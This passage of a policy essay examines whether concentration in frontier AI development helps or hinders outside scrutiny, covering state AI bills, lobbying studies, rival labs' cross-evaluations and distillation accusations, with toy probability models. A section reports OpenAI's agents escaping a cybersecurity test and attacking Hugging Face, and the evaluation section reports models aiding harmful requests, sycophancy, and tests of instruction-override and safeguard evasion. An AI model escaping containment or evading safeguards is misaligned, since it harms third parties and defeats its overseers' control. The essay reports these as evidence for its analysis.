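The clearest case of a weakened AI rule began with California's SB 1047, which Wiener introduced in 2024. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut the models down. It would also have let the attorney general sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The Legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

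In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to very large models. SB 53 lacked the earlier bill's audits, shutdown requirement and broad liability for catastrophes, and legislators had softened other parts of it before it passed. His objection therefore can't fully explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other, and the changes match much of what the companies had wanted.

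This doesn't prove that the large companies caused SB 1047's defeat. Some prominent academics also opposed the bill, and the investment firm Y Combinator organised a letter against it that more than a hundred start-up founders signed. Small companies can therefore lobby together when someone else does the organising, which makes Olson's argument less decisive for a fragmented field.

The version of New York's RAISE Act awaiting the governor's signature in late 2025 would have prohibited the release of "high-risk models", according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). The final law instead resembles SB 53. Both states therefore regulated leading developers over the industry's objections, but less strictly than legislators had first proposed.

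The most detailed count of such methods comes from Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 ways companies can bend AI policy, including lobbying, hiring former officials and sponsoring research, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had made while discussing capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around the time of three international AI summits.

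This study doesn't show how much capture occurs, which Birhane and colleagues say they didn't try to measure. The results depend heavily on the source of the articles, since lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own collection but only 3% of the Reuters reports. The list of methods is broad. It includes hyping technology and breaking existing laws, and a company can do both without influencing any regulator. Two people read each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 they didn't agree on any method until they discussed it.

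Interviews with 17 experts on US AI policy, reported in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, give a better idea of how influence works. Fifteen said that companies influence which issues officials discuss at all, while 13 mentioned direct advocacy. If they are right, some of the most important influence can't be found by looking at changes to bills.

### Rules that burden smaller rivals

Large companies sometimes ask for stricter rules. When Congress debated giving the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco in 2009, Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, supported the bill and its smaller competitors fought it. Testing and reporting cost Philip Morris little per pack, but the same rules could ruin a small manufacturer. For a company with $2 million in revenue, $500,000 in compliance costs would take a quarter of it.

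Macedoni and Weinberger (2024), in *Lobbying for Regulations*, found that companies with higher sales were more likely to support restrictive rules. They trained software to classify companies' lobbying reports as supporting or opposing stricter rules, and its classifications matched those of human readers about 86% of the time. A company at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to support restrictive rules than one at the 25th. The link was stronger in concentrated industries and where rules imposed mostly fixed costs, which don't grow with sales. Companies with a lot of debt or specialised equipment were more likely to oppose regulation, so the theory gives no simple prediction for AI developers that borrow heavily to build data centres. Singla found instead that large firms oppose regulation in general but push for rules that hurt small ones.

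In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, called Anthropic's support for regulation a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing". Townhall's column develops the argument by noting that Amodei wants compulsory audits, a fixed cost that a large company can easily absorb, but that he doesn't mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic more as its products did more harm.

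The theory that large AI firms use regulation to hold back smaller rivals fits SB 53 poorly, because the law's size thresholds spare those rivals and put most of the cost on large companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The theory would better fit a licensing system that made every developer pay for the same tests. The concern raised in Townhall is more about Meta, because new rules could restrict its open models. Meta can afford any audit, so that would be one large company using the law against another.

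### Funding and staffing the watchers

A company can also weaken scrutiny by influencing the people who examine it. Publishers that license their articles to OpenAI have a conflict of interest when they cover it. The most serious accusation concerns METR, the nonprofit that examined the Hugging Face attack and now has employee-like access to Anthropic. After Amodei named METR as the kind of group companies should let in, Sacks wrote that it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", according to Townhall.

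METR says it accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations and relies on donations, though companies have given it free access to models and computing credits. That doesn't fully answer Sacks, who complained about donors and personal ties, and some of those ties exist. METR began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, which received about $1.5 million in 2022 on the recommendation of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Its co-chief executive at the time, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

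These ties are a reason to check METR's work, but they don't show that it is biased. Its report on the Hugging Face attack can't settle whether it is, because the report embarrassed Anthropic's rival. A better check would be to compare METR's findings on Anthropic's models with those of Britain's government-funded AI Security Institute. If METR regularly missed or played down problems that the institute found, Sacks would have a much stronger case.

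Concentration makes an evaluator's position more awkward even without shared donors. Only a few companies have frontier models to examine, so an evaluator that offends one of them could lose access to much of its field. If there were two hundred such companies, losing access to one would matter less.

Officials also move between government and the companies. In early 2026 Sacks complained that President Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site. Birhane and colleagues found ten cases of officials moving between government and industry, or holding conflicting roles in both. In four, the official still had a stake in a company while in office. But banning such moves would make it harder for governments to hire people who understand how frontier models are built, and there are already too few of them.

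### The White House accord

In the accord of 29 September 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia promised internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. Trump could bring together most of the leading American developers in one day because there were so few of them. He couldn't have done that with two hundred companies, and it would have been hard to notice if some had stayed away.

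But no court can enforce the accord the companies signed, and Trump called it only "morally binding". They may have agreed so quickly because it requires little of them. The accord could also harm the public if Congress treats self-regulation as a reason to delay a law. It hasn't protected the companies from other scrutiny so far, and the Federal Trade Commission has gone ahead with its inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI. The accord's value will become clearer when an auditor gives one of the six companies an unfavorable finding.

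### How to recognise capture

Large firms' political power offsets the extra scrutiny they attract only if it prevents more consequences than the scrutiny adds. In the earlier toy model, watchers found 80% of problems in a field of five firms, but at best 23% in a field of twenty equally risky ones. Suppose officials act on 60% of the problems found at small firms. In the field of twenty, they would act on at most about 14% of all problems. With five large firms, they would act on a smaller share than that only if they acted on fewer than about 17% of the problems found. For that to happen, the large firms' influence would have to block more than 70% of the consequences that small firms would face for the same number of discovered problems.

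That test is demanding only if watchers are very short of time. If they have enough staff to examine twenty firms well, concentration adds little scrutiny, and even mild political influence could cancel what it adds.

The best evidence of capture would be officials acting less often against companies with more political influence after similar failures. The record so far doesn't fit a simple version of this pattern. Anthropic spends more on lobbying than OpenAI, yet the government has excluded it from Pentagon work and forced two of its models off the market. Political friendships may matter more than lobbying budgets. According to Oikonomikos Tachydromos, technology policy analyst Gregory Allen told the Financial Times that even written US policy on AI resembles letters to individual companies more than general rules. Officials who decide case by case can more easily favour one company or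 punish another.

If leading companies had captured legislation, they would repeatedly get legislators to remove audits and other forms of access from bills but keep the parts that require only published promises. SB 53 lost its audits in this way, whereas the federal FRONTIER Act still contains them. If Congress passes that bill without its audits after the companies lobby against them, the case for capture will be much stronger.

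## What is lost when fewer competitors watch one another

If Congress passes a law without audits, competitors may be the only outsiders who can judge a frontier developer's work in technical detail, and a concentrated field has fewer competitors. According to the sixth premise, other outsiders examine a few famous firms so much better than many small ones that the public still benefits overall.

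### What competitors can see

Researchers at Anthropic or Google DeepMind train models much like OpenAI's, so they can understand how OpenAI works more quickly than an official can. They already have their own tests and can buy access to most released models.

Developers learn about one another through hiring, too. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within two weeks. Researchers can more easily speak this bluntly when a rival will hire them, unless a contract forbids it, as OpenAI's exit agreements did until Vox exposed the terms. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) notes that OpenAI was the only company it covered that had published its full whistleblowing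 policy, and that OpenAI did so only after press reports about those restrictions.

Rivals may also profit from exposing a company. Suppose a scandal costs a developer $100 million in sales, all of which go to its competitors. Four equal rivals would gain $25 million each, while nineteen would gain about $5 million each. A $10 million investigation would then be worth paying for to any of the four, but to none of the nineteen. Each company in a concentrated field therefore has more reason to investigate its rivals, although there are fewer companies to do it.

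Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about their rivals' failures. One that publicises a rival's failures risks having its own publicised in return, and a scandal can make customers distrust every chatbot or bring new rules for the whole industry. Five companies can keep an unspoken agreement not to expose each other more easily than twenty can. Some also depend on each other's owners or investors for money and computing power.

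Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that these restraints matter. Clients and competitors together were the first to expose only 4.6% of the frauds that management had not revealed. But a company can examine a rival's chatbot by questioning it, and it has no such access to a rival's accounts.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, and both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. An automated tester built on Claude played the user in long simulated conversations, and another copy of Claude scored the replies, usually with the name of the model that wrote them hidden.

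GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped the simulated users with plainly harmful tasks, such as planning terrorist attacks, and in most cases the tester only had to ask. Anthropic also reported that o3, a competitor's model, matched or beat Anthropic's best public models on most of the tests. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users too readily.

OpenAI (2025) found that Claude was about as good as o3, or slightly better, at following its developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. Claude did worse than o3 and o4-mini when testers tried to get around its safeguards. On tests of factual accuracy, it declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, so it avoided many errors but was less useful.

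The exercise's effect is hard to judge. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, launched earlier in August, was better at resisting misuse and less sycophantic. But it said Anthropic's findings broadly matched problems it was already working on. Anthropic reported significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.1. Both new models came out about a month after the testing ended, so the companies had probably already done most of this work.

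The tests also show how much even an expert rival can miss. Each company tested the other's released models through the developer API, with some safety filters relaxed. Anthropic couldn't use tests that required reading the models' private reasoning, and GPT-5 was not yet available. Anthropic's tools were designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 clearly misused them in about 6% of the conversations. So even a rival needs some time to learn about an unfamiliar model.

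Bowman and colleagues expect joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety work because they take so much organising. Five companies can form 10 pairs, but twenty can form 190, so the companies in a fragmented field could hardly all test one another this way. Bowman and colleagues think publishing the tests for anyone to use would work better on a large scale.

### Rivals' criticism of xAI

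Rivals can criticise each other in public without an agreement to do so. In July 2025, Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had released its new model without a system card, the document in which developers usually describe their safety tests. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless". Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible" and said it was unclear whether Grok had received any safety training.

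Anyone could see that the document was missing, but Barak and Marks could speak with authority about what other developers normally do. Even so, Futurism quotes Barak as saying that he hadn't wanted to post about Grok's safety "since I work at a competitor", a position that can make even correct criticism seem self-interested.

OpenAI was open to a similar charge. It had released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. GPT-4.1 was one of the two models that Anthropic found most willing to help with harmful requests. A company with such a gap in its record has good reason to fear retaliation.

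xAI published a safety document for Grok 4 on 20 August, about six weeks after the release. The rivals' criticism may have helped, but Grok had also caused a public uproar that July by posting antisemitic messages. But xAI was still among the least open developers in the transparency index later that year.

Anthropic has agreed to a computing deal with SpaceX, which owns xAI. Anthropic's researchers can still criticise xAI's Grok, but the company now has a commercial reason to prefer that they don't.

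### Accusations of copying

Anthropic has been much more outspoken about Chinese competitors. It accuses several of distilling Claude, which means training their own models on Claude's answers. Developers often distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors to distill Claude and doesn't sell access to it in China.

| Anthropic's accusation | Companies accused | Alleged scale | Companies' initial response |
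|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts | No public reply |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts | No reply to a request for comment |
| September 2026 | Moonshot, DeepSeek, Xiaomi | In one case involving Moonshot, nearly 300,000 customer requests, with 5,380 fraudulent accounts | Moonshot declined to comment, and the others didn't respond |

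Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the figures for February, and TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports the three companies' silence. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* describes the June accusation, which Anthropic made in a letter to two US senators.

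NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that in the September case, Moonshot secretly passed its customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as its own. One customer had uploaded footage from hundreds of Chinese surveillance cameras, some of them outside military sites, and the footage ended up with an American company. If this is true, a competitor discovered a serious breach of privacy that Moonshot's customers had no way to notice.

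Few other outsiders could have found this. Anthropic says it traced the February accounts through internet addresses and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It says it caught MiniMax before that company released the model it was training. Anthropic noticed Moonshot, MiniMax and Xiaomi because they were using its service, so their relative obscurity didn't protect them.

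But outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's records. Lawfare points out that students, professors, software developers and resellers also use the Chinese services that provide hidden access to Claude, so traffic from such a service doesn't prove that an AI company sent it. Just Security notes that OpenAI and Google reported similar activity in February. Their reports make Anthropic's claims more plausible, though all three companies have the same commercial interest in stopping others from copying their models.

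The White House made its own accusation in July, when Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes a statistical analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. That fits the accusation, but a model can also learn the name from Claude's writing on public websites. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers found the evidence for distillation lacking.

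China's government has answered more forcefully than the companies. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that its Commerce Ministry called the American claims groundless and said distillation is a normal practice that US companies also use. That is true of distillation, but it doesn't address the alleged fake accounts. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said the claims were meant to hold back China's AI industry.

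Anthropic has a commercial interest in accusing its competitors of copying its models. Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, explains that the company used its February findings to argue for US limits on chip exports, which would slow those competitors. The accusations could still be true, and Anthropic also says that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which would matter to the public. But competitors look hardest for problems that cost them money, so they may overlook dangers that don't.

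Exposure does not seem to have ended the copying. However, Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers the period from December 2025, so some of the activity may have come before the February accusation. The clearest change is that the accusers, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have since April exchanged information about copying through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic believes that antitrust law still makes such exchanges difficult. Three American companies can probably share evidence against Chinese rivals more easily than against one another.

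### The break-in at Hugging Face

Sometimes a company investigates because it was a victim. Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI traced the attack to its own AI agents, which had escaped from a cybersecurity test. In its August report on the attack, METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part.

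The attack ended on 13 July, so OpenAI took a week to find out what its agents had done. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked, but OpenAI had the records that showed who was responsible. The outside investigation and the official probes came after the two companies disclosed the attack.

This case supports having many independent companies more than having many frontier developers. Hugging Face mostly distributes other companies' models and doesn't seriously compete to build the most capable ones. It would have noticed the attack even if OpenAI had been the only frontier developer. But if OpenAI had owned Hugging Face, people outside the company might never have heard about it.

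### Adding rivals to the toy model

The earlier toy model left out competitors. Suppose that each rival independently has a chance q of finding a given problem. A firm in a field of n firms has n − 1 rivals, so the chance that somebody finds it is

1 − e^(−h/1000) × (1 − q)^(n−1)

where h is still the number of useful hours that outsiders spend at each firm: 1,600 with five firms and 100 with twenty.

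| Each rival's chance of finding the problem (q) | 5 firms | 20 firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 0.095 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The two fields do equally well when (1 − q)^15 = e^(−1.5), which makes q about 0.095. When q is higher, twenty firms are better. The 400 hours that outsiders need to learn about each firm don't affect this result, because they reduce h by the same amount in both fields. If outsiders concentrate on eight of the twenty firms, the break-even value of q falls slightly, to about 0.085.

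At the break-even point, a field of ten does worse than either the smaller or the larger field, with a chance of only 0.78. Outsiders have much less time for each firm than in the smaller field, and there are too few rivals to make up for it. These numbers are invented, but AI has about ten leading developers, so the possibility deserves attention.

Even if each rival had only a one-in-ten chance of finding a given problem, nineteen rivals alone would find 85% of all problems. The fraud figures give little reason to expect so much from competitors, although they measure something different: who exposed a known fraud first.

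The formula also assumes that rivals' searches are independent, but OpenAI noted that many of Anthropic's tests resembled its own research. If all rivals succeed or fail together, nineteen are no more likely to find the problem than one. In that case, with q at 0.15, the chance of finding the problem drops from 0.96 to 0.23 in the field of twenty, but only from 0.89 to 0.83 in the field of five.

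Small rivals may also lack the staff and computing power to test a leader properly. Suppose each of the twenty firms is a quarter as large as each of the five and puts in a quarter of the effort. If a large rival has a 0.15 chance of finding the problem, a small one has about a 0.04 chance. The chance that somebody finds it is then 58% with twenty firms and 89% with five. Published tests would help small companies, but if they all ran the same tests, their findings would overlap more.

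Finally, a company that finds a problem at a rival may keep it to itself. At q = 0.15, twenty firms remain better only if rivals report more than about 63% of what they find. Barak hesitated to mention a missing document that anyone could look for, so he might have been even more reluctant to publish a finding from private tests. A company can also warn its rival privately, which may get the problem fixed but doesn't inform the public.

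### Where each arrangement works better

These corrections all favour the field of five, but the formula is based on the assumption that outsiders and rivals could find all the same problems. In practice, they have access to different information. Officials and invited evaluators can sometimes question staff, read internal documents and examine unreleased models. Rivals mostly have to rely on what a company has released or what its former employees are free to tell them.

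When the danger is inside a laboratory, a few closely examined firms are better than many that outsiders barely know. Fifteen more competitors would have had little chance of noticing that an unreleased OpenAI model was about to attack Hugging Face. Outsiders with enough time and access might have noticed, especially if OpenAI had told them about the irregular activity it saw in May. This advantage disappears if the few leading firms refuse access, as they can where the law doesn't require it.

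Having many competitors is more useful when the danger lies in a product that anyone can test, particularly an open-weight model. The rivals must be large enough to run serious tests, must not all run the same ones, and must be free of commercial ties that would discourage them from publishing the results. They could then catch flaws that a handful of similar companies, and the officials who rely on those companies' tests, would all miss.

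Competition doesn't help expose misconduct when rivals profit from it too. The nudify trade has well over a hundred sites, but an operator that reported a competitor for making fake nude images would draw attention to its own business.
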